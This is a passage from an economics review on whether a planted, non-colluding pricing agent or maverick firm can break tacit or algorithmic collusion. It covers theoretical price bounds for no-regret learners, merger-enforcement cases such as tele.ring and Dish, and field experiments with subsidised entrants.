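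When cartel members share profit equally, the ceiling is exactly (ln N + 1)/N if there are many rounds and small price steps. If they share it unequally, a seller with no more than the median profit could earn up to 2/N, which raises the ceiling to (2 ln N + 4)/N in the published proof. That is above 1 for fewer than nine sellers, so it sets no useful limit for small markets, but much of the slack comes from rounding. With very small price steps, the same argument gives the ceilings in the last column below.

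| Sellers | Price under the fixed 1/N threat | Price under the random threat | Ceiling for any seller with at most median profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The theorem doesn't extend to the most profitable seller. Suppose one favoured seller always charges just under 1 and serves every buyer, while the others charge 1 and earn nothing. The others threaten each other with a price of 0 but make no threat against the favoured seller. If the favoured seller switches to a no-regret strategy, it learns that its existing price is best, so buyers pay the same as before.

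In this model, the regulator should choose one of the less profitable suppliers as Gal's subsidised disruptor. Collina and colleagues similarly suggest that auditing low-profit sellers may do more good than concentrating on the most profitable ones. However, the model assumes that any seller can serve the whole market, and a supplier with low profits may be too small to take as many customers from its rivals as Gal requires.

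### Two sellers and no threats

In a two-seller market, prices can stay high when one seller is a learner, even if neither seller threatens the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) pairs a no-regret learner with a seller that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the learner does. Suppose the random price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner then does best by charging 0.50, which wins the sale in half the rounds and earns it an average of 0.25 per round. The random seller sells whenever its price is below 0.50 and earns an average of 0.125 per round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to 0.

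The random seller can do better with a distribution like the punisher's in the four-seller example. In numerical calculations, the most profitable fixed distribution earned each seller about 0.37 per round, at an average price of 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues could prove only much smaller figures, but their proof covers every no-regret strategy and any opponent that earns at least as much as it would by setting prices uniformly at random. They also proved similar results for buyers who don't all choose the cheapest product, as long as every buyer purchases something.

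The random seller has a lot of regret because the learner keeps charging just under 1, and the random seller could have earned almost 1 per round by charging slightly less. But that comparison holds the learner's prices fixed, when the learner would have lowered its prices too. The random seller therefore does well to pass up those sales, and the learner also gains from the high prices. A learner planted in a two-seller market could easily become part of a profitable high-price arrangement.

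A more demanding kind of learner, one with no swap regret, doesn't solve this. For each price such a learner has used, no other price would have done better in the same rounds. When it competes with the best random seller, neither can gain noticeably by changing its algorithm, so the high price is an equilibrium.

However, if both sellers have no swap regret, the price does become competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed that regulators audit sellers for this property. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) pointed out that a seller manipulating a learner in this way would fail its version of the audit. In a two-seller market, auditing both sellers could therefore make the price competitive where planting one well-behaved learner would not.

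### When the other sellers adapt

The results for larger markets assume the other sellers fixed their strategies before the learner arrived. Collina and colleagues also considered sellers that know who has defected and settle on a new equilibrium among themselves. The price can then stay near 1 for any number of sellers. The remaining cartel members keep charging 1 and threaten each other with a price of 0 but ignore the learner. The learner discovers that a price just under 1 wins every round and keeps charging it.

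In this arrangement the learner takes the entire profit. The others have almost nothing to gain by leaving, because a price cut would earn them a profit for only one round before the price fell to 0. But they earn nothing by staying, and real firms seem unlikely to accept that for long.

Collina and colleagues therefore devised another arrangement for markets with at least four sellers. One seller other than the learner acts as leader and draws random prices, as in the two-seller market, while the rest keep their prices at 1 and threaten each other. The leader and the learner then share the profit. With the distribution that worked best in the two-seller calculations, each would earn about 0.37 and buyers would pay 0.74, regardless of the number of sellers. The rest still earn nothing unless they take turns as leader. If the three non-learners in a four-seller market took turns, each would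 earn about 0.12 on average, roughly half of what it earned when all four colluded.

Whether AI agents would adapt like this depends on how they work. A reinforcement-learning agent whose policy is frozen after training can respond only in ways it has already learned. A language-model agent might work out from past rounds that one seller doesn't respond to threats, and its operator can also change the prompt. The favourable result for a single learner therefore matters most before the others have had a chance to adjust.

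### Several learners

Adding more learners gives a guarantee that the other sellers cannot undo by adapting. Collina and colleagues proved that with M no-regret sellers, the long-run price is at most

M / e^(M − 1)

whatever the other sellers do and however many of them there are. The limit is 0.74 for two learners, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five. With one learner the formula gives 1, which is no restriction at all.

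The bound follows from the earlier limit on the market price. If the price is D, the M learners together earn at most D, so at least one earns no more than D/M. Putting c = D/M into the earlier formula and solving for D gives the bound. A single learner can have no regret at a price just under 1 because it wins every round. If two learners share the market at that price, each could have earned more by undercutting the other.

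Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, had proved the equivalent result for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bidders in such an auction push the price up from 0, just as sellers push it down from 1. If two no-regret bidders both value an item at 1, the auctioneer may receive as little as 0.26. In this worst case, the bidders submit the same random bid as each other in every round, which independent programs have no obvious way of doing.

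When every seller uses a common no-regret algorithm, prices can fall much further than the bound requires. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that two sellers reach competitive prices if both use "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose a price whose average past payoff is well below the best. But the proof allows for a very large number of rounds, which includes a factor of about 10^78 with only 20 possible prices. Convergence was much faster in simulations by Nisan and Zerah (2026). In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, they ran two algorithms of this kind in Calvano's two-seller market with 15 possible prices, and both converged to the competitive price within a million rounds.

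Nisan and Zerah also proved that in this kind of market, two sellers reach approximately competitive prices if both learn to avoid any price that some other price has beaten in almost every past round. Calvano's Q-learning agents don't meet this condition. They consider future profit, so they may keep charging a high price even though a lower one would always have earned more in the current round. No-regret learning doesn't guarantee competitive prices. If buyers cannot walk away, two no-regret sellers can sustain arbitrarily high prices by charging one high price in most rounds and a far higher one in the rest. Neither has regret because a seller who always charged a price low enough to win buyers in the ordinary rounds would lose most of the profit from the exceptional ones.

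### Different products, shorter horizons and actual punishments

The price ceilings of Collina and colleagues apply to identical products. In Lee's four-seller market, products differ, so the other sellers still earn some profit when a learner undercuts them. Suppose the other three hold a common price long enough for the learner to find its best response. According to the demand rule, they earn most by charging about 1.75, and the learner responds by charging about 1.47. The average price is then 1.68, roughly halfway between the monopoly price of 2.05 and the competitive price of 1.33.

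Each of the three earns 0.117 per round, compared with 0.082 under competition, so they have an incentive to continue. The learner earns 0.224, more than the 0.201 it would earn in the full cartel. A seller committed to a price of 1.33 helps buyers more, lowering the average price to 1.49. The learner is less effective because it raises its own price when the others raise theirs, which makes a high price more profitable for them. If the cartel works this out, a planted agent that adapts may be worse than one that doesn't.

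The guarantees also need many rounds. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds the average regret of exponential weights, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards prices that would have done well so far. If a seller can earn at most 1 in a round, its average regret after n rounds with k possible prices is at most 2√(ln k / n). With 100 prices and 300 rounds, the length of the runs by Fish and colleagues, the bound is 0.25, as much as each seller earned in the four-seller cartel. Reducing the bound to 0.04 takes about 10,000 rounds, or 27 years of daily repricing. The algorithm usually does better than this worst case, but the seller also has to know what every other price would have earned, which requires the rivals' prices and a good estimate of demand.

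The ceilings are the highest prices a cartel could sustain with well-chosen threats, and nobody has shown that AI agents learn such threats. Like Calvano's algorithms, the pricing agents in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) punished a price cut briefly, and prices recovered only if both agents helped raise them. A learner that didn't go along with the increases might therefore keep prices below the ceiling, but the experiment doesn't test this, because the agent that cut its price immediately returned to its usual strategy.

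Finally, a simple pricing program is not necessarily a no-regret learner. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses firms that repeatedly estimate demand from their own prices and sales, ignore their competitors' prices, and charge whatever the estimate suggests is most profitable. These firms don't look ahead or punish anyone. Yet if they all start by experimenting within similar price ranges on the same side of the competitive price, their prices can end up well above it, in some cases at the monopoly level. Simulations based on a real market for rental apartments also produced prices above the competitive level. A regulator that wants to plant a learner would have to check how the learner's algorithm treats competitors' prices, since a short-sighted program can still help keep prices high.

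## The record of maverick firms in merger enforcement

Antitrust authorities have tried to protect mavericks for more than thirty years, and at least twice they have tried to create a replacement for one. Those attempts are the closest regulators have come to planting a divergent agent in a real market. In 2006, the European Commission let T-Mobile buy Austria's most aggressive mobile operator on condition that another price-cutter got the means to grow, and prices didn't rise. In 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice arranged for Dish, a satellite television company, to become a mobile carrier so that T-Mobile could buy Sprint, but Dish has since given up its network.

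### How one reluctant firm limits the others

*Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion* (Baker 2002) proposed rebuilding the analysis of coordination around the maverick, the firm that gains least from coordinating. Firms that coordinate often fall short of the monopoly price because some gain less from coordinating than others. The maverick is the first to stop coordinating, so the others can raise the price only as far as the maverick will accept.

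Suppose four firms would accept coordinated prices of up to $10, $12, $13 and $14. If coordination requires all four, the $10 firm is the maverick and the market price is $10. If the $14 firm buys the maverick and applies its own limit to it, the price can rise to $12. If the $13 and $14 firms merge instead, the price stays at $10. A merger could also lower the price, for example by cutting the maverick's costs so that it accepts no more than $9. The effect of a merger therefore depends on how it changes the maverick's incentives as well as on how many firms remain.

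By the same logic, a planted agent that won't go above $8 would bring the price down to $8 only if the other sellers can't coordinate without it. In Lee's four-seller market they can, so the agent would lower prices without capping them at $8.

Kwoka and colleagues list three ways Baker suggests identifying the maverick. An authority can look for the firm that starts price cuts or refuses to follow increases. It can check which firm's changes in costs or other circumstances move prices across the market. Or it can look for traits that make coordination unattractive to a firm, such as unusually low costs, spare capacity, an ability to expand secretly, or placing little weight on future profit.

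If none of this identifies the maverick, Baker would fall back on the traditional presumption that mergers in concentrated markets are harmful, partly because a random merger is more likely to involve the maverick when there are fewer firms. If two of n firms merge at random, the probability that one of them is the maverick is 2/n, which is 20 percent with ten firms and 50 percent with four.

### Mavericks in the merger guidelines

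Engel and Ockenfels, in *Maverick*, trace the term "maverick" to the 1992 American merger guidelines, which described mavericks as "unusually disruptive and competitive influences in the market". The 2010 guidelines kept the concern and gave examples, such as a firm with an incentive to lead price cuts or one that had resisted the industry's norms. The current guidelines date from December 2023 and replaced all earlier versions, according to the Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines*. In February 2025, the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that they would stay in force.

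The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 3* (2023) lists the elimination of a maverick as one of three primary factors, any of which may be enough for the agencies to conclude that a merger makes coordination more likely. The other two are high concentration and a history of attempts to coordinate. According to the law firm Cravath, a draft presumed a risk of coordination whenever a merger would eliminate a maverick, but the agencies dropped that presumption from the final text.

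Under the 2023 guidelines, a maverick lowers the risk of coordination only as long as it keeps the incentives that make it disruptive. The guidelines also treat pricing algorithms as a warning sign, because they help firms observe each other's prices and respond quickly, which leaves a price-cutter less time to win customers. A maverick among AI agents could likewise lose its incentive to diverge, and the other agents could respond quickly when it did diverge.

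Since 2004, the European Commission's merger guidelines have covered mavericks, described as firms with a history of disruptive behaviour or of not following price increases. The Commission opened a consultation on revising the guidelines in May 2025.

Authorities mention mavericks more often than they base cases on them. According to a count cited by Kwoka and colleagues, the FTC alleged that a maverick was involved in nearly 20 percent of the mergers it challenged over coordination between 1993 and 2003, usually as a supporting argument. In Europe, mavericks have come up in 22 of 274 merger investigations since 2000, and the Commission pursued the argument successfully in five of them.

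Merger enforcement makes it hard to learn how much a maverick firm affects competition. Authorities try to block or modify the mergers they consider most harmful, so researchers rarely get to observe a market that has lost its maverick without any remedy. In 2011, an American court stopped the tax-preparation firm H&R Block from buying TaxACT, a cheaper rival that had offered free online filing to everyone. In 2013, the Justice Department let the brewer AB InBev buy Grupo Modelo on the condition that it sell Modelo's American business to Constellation Brands. The government predicted higher prices in both cases, but nobody can measure the effects of the original deals because neither went ahead as proposed.

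### tele.ring and its replacement

Austria is an exception, because economists could compare prices there before and after two mergers, one involving a maverick and the other its replacement. In 2005 the country had five mobile operators. *Ex-post Analysis of Mobile Telecom Mergers* (Aguzzoni, Buehler and colleagues, 2017) puts their market shares at about 40 percent for Mobilkom, 24 percent for T-Mobile, 20 percent for ONE (later renamed Orange), 12 percent for tele.ring and 3 percent for Hutchison 3G (H3G), which had entered in 2003.

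In *T-Mobile Austria/Tele.ring* (2006), the European Commission examined how tele.ring had behaved before T-Mobile applied to buy it. The Commission found that tele.ring had more than doubled its market share in three years, while Mobilkom and T-Mobile had lost share. Of the customers who left those two in 2005 and kept their phone numbers, between 57 and 61 percent went to tele.ring. Its prices per minute had been well below those of the three larger operators since 2002. In comparisons of contracts from early 2005, tele.ring was the cheapest in 58 percent of cases and H3G in the rest.

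T-Mobile objected that these comparisons ignored handset subsidies and that tele.ring was no longer the cheapest once the subsidies were included. The Commission rejected the objection because the correction relied on T-Mobile's estimates, which didn't match what the companies had spent.

*T-Mobile Austria/tele.ring* (Luebking, 2006), a Commission official's account of the case, explains why tele.ring, a small operator, priced so aggressively. Running a network costs almost the same whether it is full or half empty, so revenue from new customers is nearly all profit. But an operator that cuts prices to attract them eventually has to extend the cut to its existing customers. If an operator with 1 million customers cuts its monthly price from €20 to €18 and gains 200,000 customers, its monthly revenue rises from €20 million to €21.6 million. If it starts with 3 million customers, the same price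 cut and gain reduce its revenue from €60 million to €57.6 million. The merger would have added tele.ring's customers to T-Mobile's base, which was already large enough to make price cuts unattractive.

The Commission therefore looked for a firm with tele.ring's incentives and found H3G. It was small, already had the lowest prices after tele.ring, and was the first choice of nearly half the customers who kept their numbers when they left tele.ring. But H3G's network covered only half the population, and it paid Mobilkom by the minute to carry calls elsewhere. This made each additional call expensive and limited how far H3G could cut its prices.

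To win approval, T-Mobile agreed to sell tele.ring's third-generation radio frequencies and many of its transmitter sites. At least half of the frequencies and most of the sites were to go to H3G. T-Mobile signed a binding agreement with H3G before the Commission made its decision. The Commission thus gave more capacity to a firm that already wanted to cut prices, and made that firm less dependent on a rival.

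Aguzzoni and colleagues, several of whom worked for the authorities involved, compared Austrian prices with those in European countries that had no mergers or new operators at the time, and found no relative increase. Schwarz (2016), in *Ex-post analysis of two mobile operator mergers in Austria*, estimates the effect after two years for light, average and heavy users, using three statistical methods for each. The nine estimates range from a rise of about 1 percent to a fall of about a third. Only four are statistically significant, all of them falls, and one of those is doubtful because Austrian prices were already on a different trend before the merger.

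These results suggest the remedy prevented harm, but don't prove it. Four operators might have been enough to keep prices down without any help for H3G. The comparison also provides little evidence about coordination itself. The Commission based its case on the competitive pressure that tele.ring exerted and left open whether the merger would also have made coordination easier.

### When the replacement bought a rival

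Seven years later, H3G bought Orange. By then H3G had 12.6 percent of Austrian subscribers and Orange had 17.1 percent. Orange's discount brand went to the market leader, now called A1, leaving three operators with 45.5, 30.4 and 24.1 percent. The Commission again attached conditions, but this time it relied mainly on newcomers that would rent capacity on H3G's network. The first didn't start selling until December 2014, almost two years after the merger.

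RTR, the Austrian telecoms regulator, found in its *Ex-post analysis of the merger between H3G Austria and Orange Austria* (2016) that prices in the second year after the merger were 22 to 31 percent higher for users who only made calls and sent texts than they would have been without it. For smartphone users, the regulator's preferred range was 50 to 90 percent. The range is wide because Austrian prices for these users had been falling faster than those elsewhere before the merger, and the higher figure assumes that they would have continued to do so. The data leave out handset subsidies. Schwarz reports that the competition authority used a different method, also found significant increases, and put the loss to consumers at between €158 million and €227 million over 2013 and 2014.

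Prices fell again after the newcomers arrived, although the Austrian competition authority, BWB, found that some were still above pre-merger levels. The conditions may therefore have worked eventually, but too late to protect customers in the first two years.

In *A Review of Post-Merger Effects and Concentration Studies*, written for the consultancy Compass Lexecon, Padilla, Klein and colleagues (2023) reviewed evidence on the Austrian merger and similar ones in Ireland, Germany and the United States. They concluded that going from four operators to three had limited effects on prices, if any, and often improved quality. The Austrian estimates conflict with their conclusion on price and don't measure quality.

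It is also uncertain how much of the Austrian increase came from losing a maverick. Schwarz lists differences between the two mergers. The first left four operators of very different sizes, including a small H3G with reason to cut prices, and its remedies took effect quickly. The second left three operators closer in size, none of them small, and its remedies came late. The increase fits the Commission's earlier reasoning that an operator with more customers has less to gain from cutting prices, but it would also fit an explanation based only on the number of competitors.

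Tele.ring and H3G cut prices because they had spare network capacity to fill, so their low prices were profitable. A planted agent that loses money by undercutting would need funding from elsewhere, and its rivals might expect that funding to end.

### Dish as a designated maverick

In the American case, the authorities had to supply most of the maverick's incentives and capacity themselves. T-Mobile had been the maverick in 2011, when the Justice Department opposed its sale to AT&T partly because the market would lose a disruptive competitor. T-Mobile's $26.5 billion deal to buy Sprint, announced in April 2018, would reduce the number of national networks from four to three. The Department objected that the two companies had driven prices down and that a market with three networks would be more prone to coordination.

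In July 2019, the US Justice Department agreed to the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint on condition that Dish became the fourth national carrier. Brome (2019) sets out the terms in *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier*. Dish would pay $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost Mobile brand and 9.3 million customers, and $3.6 billion for radio frequencies. It could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. If its own network couldn't serve 70 percent of the population by June 2023, Dish would owe a penalty of up to $2.2 billion.

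Only three months earlier, Dish Network had asked California's regulators to reject the same merger, partly because it would make tacit coordination easier. The judge who approved the deal in February 2020 expected Dish to compete as a disruptive maverick with low prices. Kwoka and colleagues objected at the time that nobody had explained how the maverick's role would pass to Dish. Other opponents pointed out that Dish would depend on T-Mobile for years, and doubted that it would ever complete its network. The U.S. Department of Justice maintained, in its reply to public objections, that the remedy addressed the harm it had alleged.

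Dish reported that it had reached 70 percent of the population by the 2023 deadline, but it struggled to attract customers. EchoStar, a satellite company with the same chairman, acquired Dish at the end of that year. In August 2025, EchoStar agreed to sell radio frequencies to AT&T, and Boost began moving to AT&T's network, with T-Mobile's as a backup (Brome, 2025, *Boost Mobile Gives up on Building Its Own Network*). Forrester (2026), in *EchoStar confirms Dish DBS bankruptcy*, puts the price at $22.65 billion, with a sale to SpaceX bringing in another $17 billion, and links both sales to regulators' pressure over missed commitments to build the network.

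Dish's wireless subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in June 2026. AT&T (2026) announced in July that it had completed its purchase. By September, three companies that had leased towers to Dish were claiming more than $7 billion (Neenan, 2026, *Dish Wireless Bankruptcy Case on Two-Week Pause for Negotiations*). Boost still operates under EchoStar, which has discussed selling it to SpaceX. But analysts doubt that a buyer would inherit Boost's right to use the other carriers' networks (de Looper, 2026, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*).

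The planted competitor has thus become a customer of two of the three companies it was meant to discipline. Those two companies can influence what each additional subscriber costs Boost. The Commission had tried to solve this problem for H3G by giving it a network. H3G had also been undercutting its rivals in the same market for years, whereas Dish had to learn a new business while building a national network. An AI agent would be vulnerable in a similar way if it rented its computing power, data or access to customers from the sellers it was supposed to undercut.

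The remedy failed, but the merger's effect on prices is still disputed. A critique in ProMarket (2021) called the approval one of the worst enforcement mistakes in decades and predicted that it would transfer billions of dollars from consumers to shareholders. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine, Regulation (2024), argues from later data on prices, investment and service quality that consumers gained substantially, even though the attempt to nurture a fourth network failed. The market may not have needed a maverick if consumers did gain, whereas the critics' view implies that Dish was too weak to make up for Sprint. Neither account isolates how much Dish lowered prices while it still had its own network.

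### Is "maverick" a useful category?

Some critics want to drop the maverick concept. Truth on the Market's *Merger Lore* mocks it as a catch-all that lets the authority object to a merger by calling one of the firms a maverick, even when the firms aren't too big and the market isn't too concentrated. Kwoka and colleagues, who want to keep the concept, also find its use inconsistent. The Justice Department fought to save T-Mobile as a maverick and later let it buy Sprint. It objected to the merger of American Airlines and US Airways partly because of US Airways' low connecting fares, then withdrew its opposition. It had earlier let Southwest buy AirTran, another low-cost airline, without mentioning mavericks.

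Companies have also used the label to argue for mergers. When the baby-food makers Heinz and Beech-Nut wanted to merge, they argued that together they could become a maverick and challenge the market leader. The European Commission cleared a merger between credit insurers in Austria partly because a newcomer, Atradius, had taken on the maverick's role. Because the concept can justify blocking, allowing or encouraging a merger, it needs a clear test.

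The theory of maverick firms is also thin. Engel and Ockenfels point out that the obvious economic reasons for aggressive pricing, such as low costs or ample capacity, should produce firms with large market shares, yet authorities often describe mavericks as small. They suggest that some managers like to beat their rivals. Kwoka's growth model offers another explanation, and Loertscher and Marx define the maverick as a firm whose presence makes coordination unprofitable for the others. An authority would look for different evidence under each account.

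In the H&R Block case, the judge wrote that the long argument over whether TaxACT was, or had once been, a maverick hadn't helped her much. She asked instead whether TaxACT played a special role in holding prices down, and concluded that it did. Her test is close to Baker's idea, and it would also suit a planted agent, since it depends on the agent's effect on prices rather than on how unusual the agent is.

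Baker and Farrell (2020), in *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis, and the Prophylactic Role of Horizontal Merger Enforcement*, argue that theory, experiments and real cases contradict the view that firms seldom coordinate without an explicit agreement. In their account, prices can also rise when firms respond to each other predictably, without any plan to deter price cuts. Because concentration makes both kinds of coordination more likely, they support a presumption against mergers that substantially increase concentration. This presumption doesn't require anyone to identify a maverick, so criticism of that label doesn't undermine it, but it also doesn't support the idea that one unusual firm is enough to break coordination.

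The hardest objection to answer is that a firm's past aggression may not predict its future behavior. For years, Southwest was the standard example of an American maverick. Kwoka and colleagues report that its cost per seat-mile was at first about 30 percent below the average of the older airlines, but only 7 percent below it by 2014. Between 2007 and 2012, Southwest cut nearly 10 percent of its domestic departures. On a 2011 call with investors, its chief executive and those of four competitors took turns promising to hold or reduce capacity, with Southwest promising to keep its own flat or slightly down.

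An earlier study by Kwoka and two other economists found a similar pattern across routes in 2009 and 2010. Where Southwest had less than a quarter of the passengers, the older airlines' fares were about 21 percent lower than on comparable routes without it. The reduction was about 30 percent where Southwest had between a quarter and a half, but only about 21 percent where it had more than three-quarters. So a maverick can keep restraining prices as it grows, but regulators can't assume that its effect will grow in proportion to its size.

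## Field evidence on entrants and on markets where only some firms use algorithms

A merger changes so much at once that it rarely shows the effect of a single aggressive seller. Governments and researchers have also deliberately added sellers to real markets, in two cases at random. Prices usually moved by only a few percent, and after Chile opened public pharmacies, private ones charged slightly more. The most encouraging result comes from German petrol stations, where margins in small local markets rose only if every station had adopted pricing software.

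### Paying new sellers to enter

The closest thing to a randomised trial of a subsidised competitor is Bergquist and Dinerstein (2020), *Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets*, which studied 60 open-air maize markets in western Kenya. The markets are typically held once a week, and traders often sell from trucks parked side by side. The median market has three traders, and most traders know each other very well. Only 30 percent of traders admitted to an explicit price agreement, but 72 percent were in a market where at least one trader reported one that day.

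Bergquist and Dinerstein first checked whether the traders behaved like a cartel. They paid every trader in a market a bonus for each kilogram sold, which worked like a cut in costs, and prices fell by only 22 percent of the bonus. The shape of demand could also explain such a small fall, so they gave shoppers random discounts to measure how purchases respond to price. Together, the results of the two experiments are consistent with traders maximising their joint profit. The median trader's markup was 39 percent of the price.

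They then chose three outsiders at random for each market and offered them between $49 and $148 for each weekly visit over four weeks. To collect the money, an outsider had to arrive with a truck and at least 15 bags of maize, stay for at least an hour and try to sell. The lowest offer attracted 12 percent of those who received it and the highest 42 percent, although the highest exceeded the average trader's daily profit before fixed costs. On average, the offers added 0.6 traders per market day, an increase of 16 percent. Prices fell by 0.6 percent, or about 1 percent for each trader who came, and the drop was only marginally significant.

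Newcomers may have increased competition more when they had no existing contacts in the market. Bergquist and Dinerstein estimated how much weight traders put on each other's profits, on a scale where 0 means independent competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The estimate was 0.95 when the newcomer already had contacts in the market and 0.44 when it had none. These figures depend on a model of demand and costs, and their margins of error overlap widely, so the difference is only suggestive.

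A newcomer with contacts would have reason to join the cartel, since people it knows can tell it the going price, and it probably earns more at that price than in a price war. The subsidy didn't discourage this, because traders received it for turning up, whatever they charged. Newcomers without contacts also seemed less willing to accept the offer, perhaps because they expected to earn less. This is a problem for Gal's idea of auctioning the disruptor's role, because the lowest bid might come from the seller that expects to cooperate best with its rivals. The contract would therefore have to require the winner to charge a low price. The trial also lasted only four weeks, and Bergquist and Dinerstein note that traders who plan to stay longer may find it worthwhile to build the contacts that make collusion easier.

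Some potential entrants join incumbents before competing with them. Engel and Ockenfels describe the Netherlands' 2000 auction of mobile licences, which had five licences for sale, five incumbents and several potential newcomers. Although the regulator had hinted that it wanted newcomers to do well, all of them except Versatel teamed up with an incumbent. Versatel bid on its own, and one of the incumbents accused it of bidding only to raise its rivals' costs or win concessions from them.

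New shops lowered prices more clearly in the Dominican Republic. A welfare programme there gives poor families a debit card that works only in approved shops, most of them grocers, and the government limits how many shops it approves. For *The Causal Effect of Competition on Prices and Quality*, Busso and Galiani (2019) had the programme admit a random number of extra shops, up to three, in each district. Across 72 districts, 61 shops joined. Six months later, prices were 2 to 6 percent lower, with larger drops where more shops had joined.

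The new shops were ordinary businesses seeking a profit. According to Busso and Galiani, their entry increased the number of approved shops by 26 percent in the districts that received them, and customers reported better service. The experiment didn't test whether the existing shops had been coordinating, so it can't show that the newcomers broke up a cartel. It does give a rough idea of what an ordinary extra seller can achieve, which a divergent agent would have to beat.

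### Public competitors and split markets

A state-run shop resembles a divergent agent more closely, because it isn't meant to maximise profit. Mexico and Chile introduced public sellers that charged about a third of the private price for goods that were less attractive or harder to get. Private prices fell slightly in Mexico and rose slightly in Chile.

Mexico's state milk company, Liconsa, sells subsidised milk through its own shops. *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (Jiménez-Hernández and Seira, 2022) tracked household purchases as more than 1,500 new shops opened at different times. A year after a shop opened, households in the area were 10 percentage points more likely to buy state milk and 3 points less likely to buy private milk. Private suppliers' average price per litre had fallen by about 2.4 percent, and there was no sign that any had left the market. But the government covers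 40 to 50 percent of the cost of producing and distributing the milk, and Liconsa's 2015 budget was $514 million.

Chile's public pharmacies followed a 2008 collusion scandal involving the country's three largest pharmacy chains. A mayor opened the first one in October 2015, and by the end of 2018, 146 of 344 counties had one. In *The Economics of the Public Option*, Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024) used the different opening dates to estimate how private pharmacies responded. In the working-paper version, they report that 18 months after an opening, private pharmacies sold about 4 percent less and charged about 1 percent more.

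This happened because the public pharmacies were cheap but inconvenient. Each county had only one, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. Public pharmacies also stocked about two products per active ingredient, compared with 15 in private ones. The customers who switched to them anyway were probably those who cared most about price, and without them, private pharmacies had less reason to keep prices low.

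Suppose a private pharmacy pays $5 for a box of tablets. Sixty of its customers would pay up to $10 for the box, and forty would pay up to $15. If the pharmacy charges $10, it sells to everyone and earns $500, which is more than the $400 it would earn at $15. Then a public pharmacy draws away thirty of the customers who would pay only $10. The private pharmacy would now earn $350 at $10 but still $400 at $15, so it raises its price to $15. Splitting the customers this way raises the price even though the sellers aren't coordinating.

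Losing customers can also push prices down, since a seller may cut its price to win them back. Which effect is stronger depends largely on who leaves. In Chile, private prices rose more where the public pharmacy offered less variety, which fits the idea that only the most price-sensitive customers switched. Mexican state milk may have attracted a wider range of people. It had 13 percent of the urban market by value, compared with about 4 percent for Chile's public pharmacies. In January 2010, 15 percent of well-off Mexican households bought some, compared with 18 percent of all households. Neither study directly tests why the two countries differed.

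Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every Chilean county would reduce total drug spending by 1.6 percent, even with private pharmacies raising their prices in response. Ignoring those price increases would overstate the saving by 64 percent. People who kept buying from private pharmacies would be worse off. A planted agent with a low price and an inferior product could similarly help its own customers while leaving other sellers' customers worse off. The calculations for Lee's four-seller market cannot show this effect because the demand rule makes every buyer equally sensitive to price.

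### Free Mobile and the low-cost brands

France's fourth mobile network, Free Mobile, may have ended a form of tacit coordination that concerned products more than prices. The telecoms regulator granted it a licence in 2010, and it started selling in January 2012. Free offered unlimited plans online, without a handset or a fixed-term contract, for less than the cheapest prepaid services. The three existing operators, Orange, SFR and Bouygues, had each launched a low-cost brand a few months before Free arrived, and they matched its offers within days.

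Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021), in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion*, tried to explain why none of the three had launched such a brand earlier. A cheap brand wins customers from rivals, but some of the operator's own customers switch to it and pay less. Suppose an operator that launches one gains €30 million a year from rivals' customers and loses €20 million from its own. If it launches alone, it comes out €10 million ahead. If all three launch, their gains from one another cancel out, and each loses €20 million. They therefore have a reason to hold back together.

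These amounts are invented, but the operators' incentives in the estimated model were similar. Each could have profited from launching a cheap brand on its own even before Free arrived, unless the brand was very expensive to run. But if it had been that expensive, launching it after Free arrived would have been unprofitable too. Bourreau and colleagues concluded that the operators had probably had a tacit understanding not to launch cheap brands, and that Free's entry made this harder to sustain by giving each operator a stronger incentive to take customers from its rivals.

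The evidence for coordination is indirect because it depends on estimated profits, but the operators' history makes coordination plausible. In 2005 the French competition authority fined the same three companies €534 million for sharing strategic information and for an earlier agreement to stabilise their market shares. Low-cost plans had also been available for years in most other European countries, so the three brands were probably not a new marketing idea that happened to coincide with Free's arrival.

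Bourreau and colleagues estimate that consumers gained about €4.6 billion between 2012 and 2014, or 7.7 percent of the industry's sales. About half came from Free's plans and 31 percent from the new low-cost brands. Only 18 percent came from more intense price competition, so a study of existing plans' prices alone would have missed most of the benefit.

Idowu and colleagues cite Free Mobile as evidence that subsidised or mandatory entry can disrupt collusion. The case only partly supports this, because Free had a radio licence and a product that attracted many customers, which a small planted agent might lack. Verboven drew a different lesson, telling the American Economic Association that governments should pay more attention to removing artificial barriers to entry. Still, the three operators prepared their brands before Free had any customers, so a credible threat of entry may be enough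 to start disrupting coordination.

### When one petrol station doesn't use the software

Petrol stations sell nearly identical products and can easily observe each other's prices, so coordination is a constant concern. Engel and Ockenfels describe a comparison by Eckert and West (2004) of Ottawa and Vancouver, where tacit collusion seemed equally feasible. Prices in Ottawa varied much more between stations and over time, which Eckert and West attributed to a maverick. But other differences between the cities could also have contributed, and prices that vary more aren't necessarily lower.

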